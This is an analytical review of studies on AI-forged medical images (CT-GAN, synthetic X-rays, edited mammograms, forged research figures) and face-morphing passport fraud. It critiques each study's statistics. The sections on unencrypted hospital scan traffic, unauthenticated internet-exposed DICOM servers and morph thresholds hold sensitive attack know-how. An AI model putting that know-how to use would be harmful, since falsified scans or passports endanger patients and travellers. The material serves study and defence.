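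Mirsky and colleagues contrast the pasting result with CT-GAN's near-total success, but CT-GAN achieved that success against radiologists who did not know about the attack, while the radiologist in the pasting test was looking for fakes. The open trial, described below, is a fairer comparison, and CT-GAN still did much better there than pasting. The researchers did not test a skilled person editing by hand. They argue that this would be hard to do convincingly in three dimensions and often too slow, since a radiologist may read a scan as soon as it is taken.

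### The blind trial

In the blind trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Thirty were healthy scans with one to four injected nodules, and 30 were scans from which CT-GAN had removed every nodule. The other 20 were unaltered, and half of those showed cancer. The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience and spent about ten minutes on each scan. The AI model had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a lung cancer diagnosis competition with a $1 million prize. The researchers judged the diagnoses against nodules that other radiologists had marked in the public collection.

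| Reader | Cancer injected: reader reported cancer | Cancer removed: reader reported none | Unaltered, with cancer: reader found it | Unaltered, healthy: reader reported none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 of 30 (97%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 (100%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
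| AI screening model | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The radiologists' results on the unaltered scans show that they were competent and paying attention. These scans contained 23 real nodules, and the three radiologists found them in 60 of 69 chances. CT-GAN had removed 61 nodules from other scans, and the radiologists reported cancer at those places in only nine of 183 chances. At least one removal failed because too much added noise looked like a hazy "ground-glass" cancer.

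The radiologists agreed that about a third of the injected nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed some follow-up. More experienced radiologists rated the nodules as more malignant, but with only three radiologists, this could easily be a difference between individuals.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed abnormal, only the radiologist with five years' experience said yes, citing some noise where CT-GAN had removed a nodule. Mirsky and colleagues suggest this may reflect inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task. The radiologists were searching for large nodules, and nobody had asked them to look for signs of editing.

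A second opinion would rarely have corrected the diagnosis. All three radiologists and the AI model wrongly found cancer in 29 of the 30 scans to which it had been added. In at least 21 of the 30 scans with cancer removed, none of the radiologists found any. The edits fooled the model even though, unlike adversarial perturbations, they were not designed to do so.

Some summary figures in the published conference paper do not match its results table. The introduction gives the success rate of removal as 94% and the results section gives 95.8%, but in the table the radiologists reported no cancer in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. Counting individual nodules instead of patients gives 95%, which may explain the higher figures. The paper also says the AI model was completely fooled, but the model still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans with cancer removed. Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses*,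 a repost of a Washington Post article, gives the number of altered scans in the blind study as 70, but ten of those belonged to the open trial.

### The open trial

The researchers then told the same radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. They asked the radiologists to identify real nodules, fake nodules and places where a nodule was missing, and to rate their confidence.

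The radiologists still missed nearly all the removals. In the results table, only two of 30 judgements about places where CT-GAN had removed a nodule were right, both by the radiologist with five years' experience. In 23 judgements about places with nothing removed, the radiologists wrongly reported a removal five times. Five of their seven reports of a removal were therefore wrong.

The radiologists detected 7% of the removals. Mirsky and colleagues give their accuracy on removals as 39%, but that figure also counts correct judgements about untouched places.

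The radiologists' accuracy on injections was 61%. The scans contained 12 real nodules and seven injected ones, so a reader who called every nodule real would have scored 63%. But the radiologists did reject some of the fakes after the warning. The paper gives two figures for the success rate of injection after the warning, 60% and 70%, down from 99%. (For removal it gives 87% and 90%, while the counts in the table imply 93%.) If the radiologists caught 30% to 40% of the fakes and were still right only 61% of the time, they must also have called some real cancers fake. A patient whose real tumour is dismissed as fake may go untreated, just as if an attacker had removed it from the scan.

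The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues infer that a doctor who is likely to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion. The radiologist with five years' experience noticed a pattern that gave away several of the injections, and the researchers conclude that educating radiologists could stop some attacks. The benefit may not last, because a later version of the software might not leave the same pattern.

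### How far the results apply to hospitals

Three radiologists are a small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more would probably not have changed the results, because these three agreed so closely. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. But this only shows that these three read the scans alike. The most experienced had worked for seven years, and a chest specialist with 20 years' experience might have done better. The number of scans was also small. One radiologist reported no cancer in 27 of the 30 scans with cancer removed, a rate of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%.

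Of the 80 scans in the blind trial, three-quarters were altered and about half appeared to show cancer. A radiologist in a screening programme would see far fewer large nodules and might look harder at each one. In the open trial, half the scans were altered, so a radiologist who suspected tampering had a good chance of being right, which would not be true in a hospital where tampering is rare.

The instructions also helped the attack, because the researchers asked the radiologists to report only nodules larger than 3 mm. They had trained the removal network on tissue with no nodules above that size, so if it left a smaller one behind, the radiologists were not supposed to report it.

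The radiologists had no patient histories or earlier scans. Earlier scans would probably help most in detecting removal, since a large nodule that had vanished would need an explanation. A new nodule is less suspicious because real ones also appear between scans. Growth from one scan to the next is a strong sign of cancer. Mirsky and colleagues found they could imitate it by controlling the diameter of the injected nodule, though they left this out of the trials. An attacker with lasting access to a hospital's scans might therefore make a false tumour appear to grow.

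Further tests could expose an injected nodule, but the patient would live with the diagnosis until then. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a temporary false diagnosis would be enough for some attackers. In one of their scenarios, a political candidate withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis.

The trials covered a single disease, and the test scans came from the same public collection as the training scans. CT-GAN might do worse on images from a scanner unlike those in the collection. The researchers also used it to put tumours into MRI scans of healthy brains, but they did not show these to radiologists in either trial. The nodule-detection model dates from 2017, so its results are weak evidence about any current product. A newer model would not necessarily be safer, because one that is better at finding nodules may also be more likely to report a convincing fake.

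### Unencrypted scans and exposed servers

An attacker also has to reach the scan before the radiologist reads it. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested the security of its radiology department, using a scan of a medical dummy. They could intercept scans because the files travelled across the internal network unencrypted.

The company that supplied the hospital's PACS had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, and it told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Some older equipment could not support encryption. In a short blog post about the study, *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, Schneier (2019) doubted that makers of medical devices had thought about data integrity at all. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) reported that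 a security tester had found MRI machines on the same network as guest Wi-Fi, and patient data still travelling unencrypted. This is one tester's account, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

Some image servers are reachable from the public internet, which means that an outsider may not need to get into the hospital's network first. Several teams have counted them:

- Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers in a quick search for their 2019 paper.
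- Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, reported that more than 59 million patients' records were accessible online. That study identified 3,806 servers, fewer than 1% of which had effective controls on what a visitor could do.
- The security company TrendAI counted 3,627 servers in more than 100 countries, a third of them in the United States, as The HIPAA Journal reports.
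- Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) describes more than 30 systems in the United Kingdom that answered DICOM requests from the internet.
- Yaben and colleagues counted 3,979 in January 2026.

The counts have risen since 2019, but the teams searched in different ways, so the rise does not prove that more servers are exposed. The latest figure, 3,979, is a count of addresses, not hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five of the addresses to hospitals and a few more to clinics, although their ownership data were incomplete. They searched only five common network ports and regard their total as a minimum.

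The number of exposed servers also does not show how many would let a stranger change a scan. To get some idea, Yaben and colleagues installed six products, four PACS servers and two image viewers, on their own computers. None required users to authenticate, and the basic installations let any program that connected carry out every DICOM operation, including storing files. Many of the exposed servers may therefore accept a falsified scan.

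The team checked the exposed servers again in April and May. About half of those they could reach in January had gone by April. The team believes most of these had changed address or were temporary installations. Only 87 of the remaining services showed signs of a software update. The researchers then notified the people responsible, but fewer than 5% of the changes they saw between April and May were real improvements in security. Most of the suppliers that replied were sceptical, blamed their customers or denied there was a weakness.

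Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy servers containing 50 invented patient records for 324 days. Visitors requested the entire patient list 15 times. Twelve of these requests came from an academic institution that describes its network scans as harmless, and the rest came from two other sources. The researchers saw no attempts to download images directly and report no attempts to alter a record. This is weak evidence about what attackers want, because the decoys imitated only part of the DICOM protocol and a skilled intruder could have recognised them.

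Two recalls in 2026 concerned flaws in the software that hospitals use to store and view images. In March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified a correction to a GE HealthCare image viewer as a recall because a flaw could expose users' login details (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). A flaw in another product, IntelePACS, was more directly relevant because an attacker could use it to take over an administrator's session and then modify or delete imaging studies (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*). Neither report describes an actual attack.

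### The record of real tampering

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder altering a patient's scan. Around the time of the CT-GAN study, its lead author, Yisroel Mirsky, said in an interview reported on JD Supra that such tampering would probably become more evident within two to four years, a period that has now passed.

There is too little public evidence to settle the matter. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. Even attacks that disrupt a whole hospital can go unreported to the federal government, according to an analysis based on news reports and announcements that Van Alstin describes in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient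 care 65 times since 2022* (2026).

A hospital might never notice an altered scan, whereas it would notice an attack that delays surgery or diverts ambulances. If a biopsy found nothing where the scan showed a nodule, doctors would probably treat it as a false alarm. If a cancer was found after an apparently clear scan, they might conclude that the radiologist had missed it or that it had grown quickly. Neither event would normally lead anyone to check the file for tampering. In a case of insurance fraud, the patient would also have a reason to keep quiet. An extortionist would have to tell the hospital about the tampering, but the hospital might not make it public.

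Criminals who want money from a hospital also have easier methods. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe. Ransomware locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, and the attacker does not need to know anatomy or choose a patient. Altering a scan makes more sense for someone with an interest in one person, insurance claim or drug trial. Such cases would be rare and hard to detect, so the absence of a confirmed one is some evidence against widespread tampering but very little evidence that tampering has never happened.

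## Radiologists asked to tell real images from fakes

Once the radiologists in the CT-GAN study knew about the attack, they had to decide which nodules were real. Most later experiments have focused on this kind of judgement. Researchers show specialists a mixture of real and fake images and count how many they sort correctly. In experiments with mammograms, X-rays and single CT and MRI images, radiologists caught about 45% to 80% of the fakes on average and mistook some real images for fakes.

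The share of fakes caught means little without the false alarms, because someone who called every image fake would catch them all. Subtracting one from the other gives a fairer score, known as Youden's index:

J = share of fakes judged fake − share of genuine images judged fake

J averages 0 for a reader who guesses, no matter how often they call an image fake, and is 1 for a reader who makes no mistakes. When half the images are fake, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a J of 0.5.

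### Edited mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested an AI model and five radiologists on edited mammograms. Their dataset had 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They trained the model to recognise breast cancer and used GANs to train two generators, one to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy images and one to remove cancer from cancerous images.

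The model classified 363 of the unaltered test images correctly, and editing changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removals changed it on 42 of 44 images (95.5%) and insertions on 209 of 319 (65.5%).

Part of this gap probably arose because the model already tended to answer "no cancer", which made it easy to push toward that answer. It had found only 44 of the 74 real cancers in the test set (59.5%), while correctly clearing 319 of the 364 healthy images (87.6%). The 65.5% for insertions is high for this model, which reported cancer slightly less often on images of real cancers. Zhou and colleagues tested only one model, which they built themselves, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

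The five radiologists all specialised in breast imaging, with experience ranging from less than a year to 14 years. They labelled each image "real", "not real" or "unsure". To get used to the reduced resolution, they began with 100 mammograms that they knew were genuine. They then judged another 100 without being told that these were all genuine too. Three radiologists called 40% to 45% of these images fake. Just being asked whether the images were real seems to have made them doubt ordinary mammograms.

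In the main test, about half of the 436 images were fake, and the radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Taking longer did not obviously help. The most successful radiologist finished in 51 minutes, or about seven seconds per image, while the least experienced took 136 minutes and did little better than guessing.

### What a training session changed

The radiologists then studied 100 teaching examples. Each showed a genuine mammogram, its edited version and a picture of the differences between them. Nobody explained what to look for. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, again about half of them fake.

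Each reader's score in the table is their hits minus their false alarms, calculated from the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues published. A genuine image counts as rejected whenever the reader did not label it "real".

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | J before training | J after training | "Unsure" answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 0.29 − 0.06 = 0.23 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 | 2%, 6% |
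| 2 (13) | 0.51 − 0.35 = 0.16 | 0.65 − 0.51 = 0.14 | 0%, 0% |
| 3 (12) | 0.35 − 0.00 = 0.35 | 0.51 − 0.03 = 0.48 | 3%, 3% |
| 4 (7) | 0.71 − 0.06 = 0.65 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0%, 0% |
| 5 (under 1) | 0.44 − 0.39 = 0.05 | 0.27 − 0.35 = −0.08 | 1%, 2% |

Reader 2 caught many more fakes after training, but her false alarms rose by even more. The session made her more suspicious without making her better at telling fakes from genuine images. She accepted 64% of the genuine images that showed cancer before training and only 31% afterwards. At that rate in a clinic, she would doubt the genuine scans of most patients who needed treatment.

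Reader 3 did improve. She caught half of the fakes instead of a third, and still accepted nearly all the genuine images.

Reader 1's result depends on how her "unsure" answers are counted. After training she was unsure about 6% of the images, roughly 26. If all of these were genuine, she called about 3% of the genuine images fake rather than 15%, and her J was 0.27 rather than 0.15. She also gave unsure answers before training, so she may have become worse or stayed the same. The conclusions about Readers 2 and 3 hold either way, because Reader 2 was almost never unsure and Reader 3 improved no matter how her answers are counted.

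Zhou and colleagues concluded that the session helped everyone except Reader 5 to recognise fakes, with little or no loss of accuracy on genuine images. The J values support this only for Reader 3. The average J across all five readers fell from 0.29 before training to 0.27 after it. Zhou and colleagues also argue that hospitals could tolerate some extra false alarms, since a further check costs little. That is reasonable for Reader 3's 3%, but a hospital could hardly investigate half of its genuine mammograms.

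The experiment is weak evidence against training in general. The readers studied the examples alone for only about 20 to 30 minutes and got no feedback on their answers. A course that explained the signs of editing and corrected readers' mistakes might work better.

### Recognising an edit without recovering the diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists whether any of the women had cancer. They assumed that a radiologist who recognised a fake would not trust it, which seems fair. But their results don't show how many undetected fakes would have caused a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist might accept an edited image as genuine and still recall the patient, for example because removing a lesion left a suspicious distortion. An inserted lesion might look real but harmless. The experiment also did not test whether the model's wrong answer would influence the radiologists.

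In an earlier pilot study, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a CycleGAN on 680 images from 334 patients. One of the network's two generators added cancer to an image and the other removed it. Training rewarded them for restoring the original image after it passed through both, which discouraged unnecessary changes. Three radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recall each patient, and judged whether a computer had modified the image.

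At first the images measured only 256 by 256 pixels. One radiologist's AUC for detecting cancer fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the modified images, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The other two had lower scores on the originals, and their scores hardly changed. Only the first radiologist could recognise the modified images better than chance, and only slightly (AUC 0.66).

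Becker and colleagues then raised the resolution to 512 by 408 pixels and told the three radiologists roughly what kinds of flaw to expect. The network's grid-like patterns were easier to see in the finer images, and all three radiologists now recognised the modified images reliably, with AUCs of 0.92–0.97. But they still could not reliably tell what those images had shown before modification, and their AUCs for cancer fell from 0.77–0.84 on the originals to 0.59–0.69 on the modified images.

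These edits obscured the diagnosis more than they reversed it. The researchers scored every answer against the original image, so if the network had convincingly made healthy breasts look cancerous and cancerous breasts look healthy, the radiologists would have rated the healthy patients as more suspicious and the AUC would have fallen well below 0.5. CT-GAN came much closer to reversing the diagnosis, since radiologists who did not know about the tampering nearly always reported the false finding.

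The two mammography studies disagree about whether higher resolution helps readers detect fakes. It exposed the flaws in the CycleGAN images, but Zhou and colleagues, using a later method and much larger images, found that it made fakes harder to spot. Two of their readers also judged fakes at 1,024 by 832 pixels. Before training, Reader 1's J was 0.54 on these and 0.23 on the main set, at 1,728 by 1,408 pixels. Higher resolution gives readers more detail to check, but a good generator can use that detail to make its fakes more convincing. Neither team worked at full clinical resolution, and the original mammograms in the later study measured up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels.

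### X-rays made with ChatGPT

In March 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues in which the fakes were entirely synthetic. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic.

The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints, describes three stages:

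- The radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and gave a diagnosis for each. They did not know that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made 77 of the images. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that there were AI-generated images in the set.
- The researchers explained the purpose of the study and had the radiologists sort these X-rays into real and synthetic. Average accuracy was 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 81%.
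- The radiologists sorted another 110 chest X-rays. Half of these came from RoentGen, a diffusion model that researchers at Stanford had trained to produce chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 70%, with an interval of 62% to 78%.

The 41% is the share of unwarned radiologists who became suspicious of at least one X-ray, but several reports have mistaken it for an accuracy rate. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, for instance, gives it as the proportion of fake images that the radiologists identified. A radiologist who suspected one X-ray counts the same as one who suspected fifty, so the figure doesn't measure how many fakes each of them noticed. The rise from 41% to 75% is not an improvement in accuracy, because the two figures measure different things.

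The warning still mattered. Before receiving it, ten of the 17 radiologists had examined 77 synthetic X-rays, half of all the images they saw, without reporting that any were synthetic.

After the warning, individual accuracy on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that the radiologists missed one in five of the AI-generated X-rays. Since half the images were genuine and overall accuracy was 75%, the radiologists must also have mistaken about 30% of the genuine ones for fakes. For the RoentGen set, RSNA gives an individual range of 62% to 78%. Those are also the limits of the confidence interval for the average, so the press release may list that interval by mistake. The actual individual range was probably wider.

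The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both genuine and synthetic images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. On a synthetic X-ray, which shows no real patient, a "correct" diagnosis presumably means the finding that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to draw.

The synthetic X-rays often looked too perfect. Tordjman mentions smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, very symmetrical lungs and overly regular blood vessel patterns. Fractures were unusually clean and often crossed only one side of the bone. Hall reports that the readers' most common clue was smooth bone with an outer layer of even thickness (47%), followed by uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). The researchers expect that software updates could remove these clues.

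Four general-purpose AI models did the same sorting task:

| Model | Accuracy on the GPT-4o set |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |

The four models' accuracy on the RoentGen set ranged from 52% to 89%. GPT-4o scored 75.5%, lower than on images it had made itself. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might do better or worse. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) tested a purpose-built detector on chest X-rays. The detector caught most of the synthetic images but also flagged 59.4% of the genuine ones from an unfamiliar collection as synthetic.

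### Adding disease to a real chest X-ray

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two newer, improved image generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They asked for chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, pneumonia, fluid around the lung or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), using descriptions of disease from real radiology reports.

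Each model generated some images from the written description alone and others by adding the disease to a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. The researchers mixed the resulting 1,280 fakes with 320 genuine X-rays of patients with the same conditions. Four radiologists with four to 20 years of experience judged every image.

The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' experiment caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the genuine X-rays, which gives a J of 0.37. J was 0.5 for the GPT-4o set in Tordjman's study. Better generators may explain the difference, but the two studies also had different readers and different mixtures of images. Wang's radiologists did not know that 80% of the images were fake. They called only 37.5% of them fake, possibly because they expected far fewer fakes.

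Radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from text alone but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. When the model starts from a real X-ray, it can keep the ribs, exposure and grain and has to add only the disease. The result is close to a content edit, although the model regenerates the whole image.

The researchers also compared the sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network converts each image into a list of features, and the FID measures how much the two sets differ in the average and spread of those features. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

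| Generator and method | FID from genuine X-rays | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, starting from a real X-ray | 53 | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, starting from a real X-ray | 105 | 37.8% |
| gpt-image-2, text only | 118 | 48.7% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, text only | 144 | 63.5% |

The radiologists caught fewer fakes as the FID fell. The researchers repeatedly split the genuine X-rays into two random halves and found an average FID of 43 between them, so the FID of the best fakes was fairly close to that between sets of real images. The comparison is rough because each half contained only 160 X-rays, and smaller sets tend to give higher FIDs.

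The radiologists often disagreed about which images were fake, especially when the images were based on a real X-ray. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.13 for these images, compared with 0.31 for images generated from text. Fakes showing pneumothorax were the easiest to catch, at 55.2%, perhaps because the generators had trouble drawing the thin line at the edge of the lung. Fakes showing pneumonia were the hardest, at 39.1%.

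Wang and colleagues then retested each radiologist on the missed fakes that were based on real X-rays. They put each fake beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked the radiologist to pick the fake. The radiologists chose correctly about 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the missed fakes therefore contained visible signs that they were fake, but the radiologists needed a genuine X-ray for comparison to notice or interpret those signs. In ordinary work, they would rarely have such an X-ray beside the fake, and they would not know that one of the two images had to be fake.

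The readers in this study were not asked for diagnoses either. They received the name of the disease and a finding from the original report with each image. Nobody checked independently whether the synthetic X-rays showed the disease accurately, so some fakes that passed as real might still have looked odd to a doctor judging how ill the patient was.

### CT and MRI images

A study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, published in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026, used many more readers but far fewer images. In an online survey, 182 radiologists judged 20 synthetic images and 10 real ones. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, for a J of 0.58.

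The radiologists did best on X-rays (91% correct) and ultrasound (88%), and worse on MRI (77%) and CT (70%). AuntMinnie describes this difference as not statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. Either the number or the description may be wrong, or the researchers may have applied a stricter threshold. The 30 images included only a few of each type of scan, so one or two unusually good fakes could have lowered the CT average considerably. The three most convincing fakes were all CT images of the head, and only 24% of radiologists recognised the best one as fake.

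The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older general-purpose diffusion model, and adapted it with 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that nearly all of these images showed normal anatomy, so the study provides little evidence about fake disease. The study also tested separate images, whereas a real CT or MRI examination contains a stack of slices, and a forger would have to make the anatomy continue correctly from one slice to the next. CT-GAN avoided most of this problem by replacing only a small cube inside a real scan.

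### Experience and specialist knowledge

Years of practice made little difference in these experiments. In Tordjman's study, the radiologists' experience ranged from zero to 40 years and did not correlate with their accuracy. Cronshaw and Williams found no effect of experience or familiarity with AI among their 182 readers. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, the radiologist who caught the most fake mammograms had seven years of experience, and the one who caught the fewest had 14.

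Specialist knowledge helped a little more. Radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did significantly better than others on Tordjman's X-rays, many of which showed hands, spines and limbs. In the Edinburgh survey, readers were right 80.7% of the time when an image fell within their specialty and 76.9% of the time otherwise, a gain too small to protect a hospital from fakes. Specialists know in detail how one part of the body varies, so they may more easily notice a bone that is too smooth or a joint that is too regular.

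In one small study of skin doctors, experience seemed to be a disadvantage. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of faces with vitiligo, a disease that causes white patches on the skin. ChatGPT-5 had generated one of the four. Eight of the nine trainees identified the fake, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. The experienced group included three leading vitiligo specialists, who all thought the fake was real.

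Once they knew which picture was fake, the three specialists immediately pointed out a biological mistake. The eyebrows and beard had kept their colour where the skin was white, although hair there usually turns white too. None of the trainees mentioned this. They described odd texture or digital noise instead. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the specialists recognised the disease so quickly that they never asked whether the picture was possible. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how anyone reached a decision.

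The trainees' result is less impressive when false alarms are counted. The published accuracies imply that the trainees also called real photographs fake in 12 of 27 judgments (44%), while the experienced dermatologists did so in 40 of 66 (61%). The trainees therefore had a J of about 0.44, and the experienced group had a J of about −0.24, which is worse than guessing. Because the test included only one fake, these results may depend heavily on that picture. The trainees were also younger and may have done better because they had seen more AI-generated images. All the real photographs came from public websites, and one was a stock photograph, which may have looked too polished to an experienced clinician.

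### Forged research figures

Scientific journals also depend on experts to judge images, and their reviewers usually have fewer ways to check a figure than a hospital has to check a scan. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers would notice figures altered to reverse an experiment's result.

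The researchers chose two kinds of picture that often carry the main evidence in a biomedical paper. A western blot shows proteins as dark bands, and a darker band generally means the sample contained more of that protein. The other kind shows tumours grown under the skin of animals, often so that readers can compare their sizes with and without a treatment. The researchers used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a matching forgery of each of 52 real figures from 16 published studies. The forgeries kept the look of the originals but reversed the apparent result, so that a protein that had increased now seemed to have decreased.

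The 24 reviewers had doctoral-level training and more than five years of experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. On average, they caught 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 38.5% of the genuine figures. Their average J was therefore 0, meaning they called forged figures fake no more often than genuine ones. The best of three commercial detection programs did better, with an AUC of 0.79, but Luo and colleagues considered that too unreliable for routine use.

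Each forgery took about five to ten attempts on average, and the researchers discarded the failures, so the results don't show how often the software produces a convincing forgery. The selection still makes the reviewers' task realistic, because a dishonest scientist would also discard bad attempts. The reviewers had no training in spotting forgeries, which is normal in peer review. The study covers only two kinds of figure, and its results might not hold for microscope images or graphs.

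A reviewer may have fewer natural features to check than a radiologist. A chest X-ray shows ribs, vessels and a heart that must fit together. A western blot is a row of grey bands on a plain background, and one band can be darkened without making it inconsistent with the rest of the image. This may explain why the reviewers did worse than the radiologists in other studies, although those studies used different images and software.

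Luo and colleagues propose that journals ask for the uncropped originals, such as the full membrane of a blot or time-stamped photographs of the tumours, and that editors check the files' metadata. They also want reviewers to look for biological errors, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grew impossibly fast. They did not test whether these checks would work. A forger might also be able to generate a convincing "original", but would then have to keep several images and their records consistent.

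### Fake X-rays as evidence for a claim

The X-ray researchers mention fraud more often than any other misuse. Tordjman warns about fabricated fractures in lawsuits and insurance claims, and about people with Munchausen syndrome, who feign illness. Wang and colleagues add false certificates of disability or unfitness for work. Neither their paper nor Hall's article describes an actual case, and the experiments cannot show how common such fraud is.

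Someone making a false claim would have advantages over the attackers in the CT-GAN study. The claimant would submit the image themselves, so they would not have to break into a hospital. They could generate many versions and choose the best. If they had a normal X-ray of their own, they could have a model add disease to it, the method that produced the most convincing fakes in the 2026 experiment. The bones would then match their earlier X-rays.

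An assessor who judged X-rays by eye would also raise many false alarms. If one in 1,000 submitted X-rays was fake and the assessor performed like the radiologists in Wang's study, the assessor would miss more than half of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 170 honest claimants for every fake caught.

Insurers and courts have more time than a radiologist with a full list of patients, so they can ask the hospital for the original file or have the claimant X-rayed again. A second X-ray works best for lasting conditions such as an enlarged heart, which would normally still be visible months later. Pneumonia or a small pneumothorax may have cleared up by then, so a normal second X-ray would not prove that the first was fake.

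## Passport photographs that match two people

A border officer has to decide whether a passport photograph shows the person at the desk. Face morphing makes one photograph pass for two people. Software lines up pictures of both faces and blends them into a single face that resembles each. Morphing is a content edit because it puts one person's features into another person's photograph.

The fraud usually needs an accomplice. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which someone with no criminal record applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their face with that of someone whose record prevents them from travelling. If the passport office accepts the photograph, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use, and an officer who checks its paper, printing and chip will find nothing wrong.

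Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014), in *The Magic Passport*, introduced researchers to the idea of a passport photograph that matches two people, using a story about a wanted criminal who asks a friend for help with a holiday flight. The University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* page credits the team with first showing that automatic face recognition is very vulnerable to such photographs. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) report in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* that face comparison experts also failed to recognise any of the 2014 study's 18 altered photographs as morphs.

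### Why one picture matches both people

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to calculate a similarity score. Grother, Ngan and Watson explain in *NIST Symposium* that the system's owner sets a threshold and that the software treats any score above it as a match.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60. At an automated gate, the morph scores 0.74 against a live picture of the accomplice and 0.68 against a live picture of the other traveller, so the gate opens for both. An ordinary photograph of the accomplice might score only 0.20 against the other traveller. A morph M works for two people, A and B, if the lower of its two scores s reaches the threshold T:

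min( s(M, A), s(M, B) ) ≥ T

Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop the second traveller in this example. It would also turn away some honest passengers, because ageing and poor lighting lower the score between a person and their own passport photograph.

NIST's tests show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) measured how often both people matched the same morph. One program designed to resist morphing accepted both people for only 4.8% of morphs, but it failed to match 11.2% of ordinary photographs to the right person. Another missed only 1.2% of ordinary matches but accepted both people for 39% of morphs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, by May 2026 seven years of development had made leading companies' software much better at ordinary matching but little better,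 if at all, at rejecting morphs. This may be because software that tolerates more change in a person's appearance also tolerates some of another person's features.

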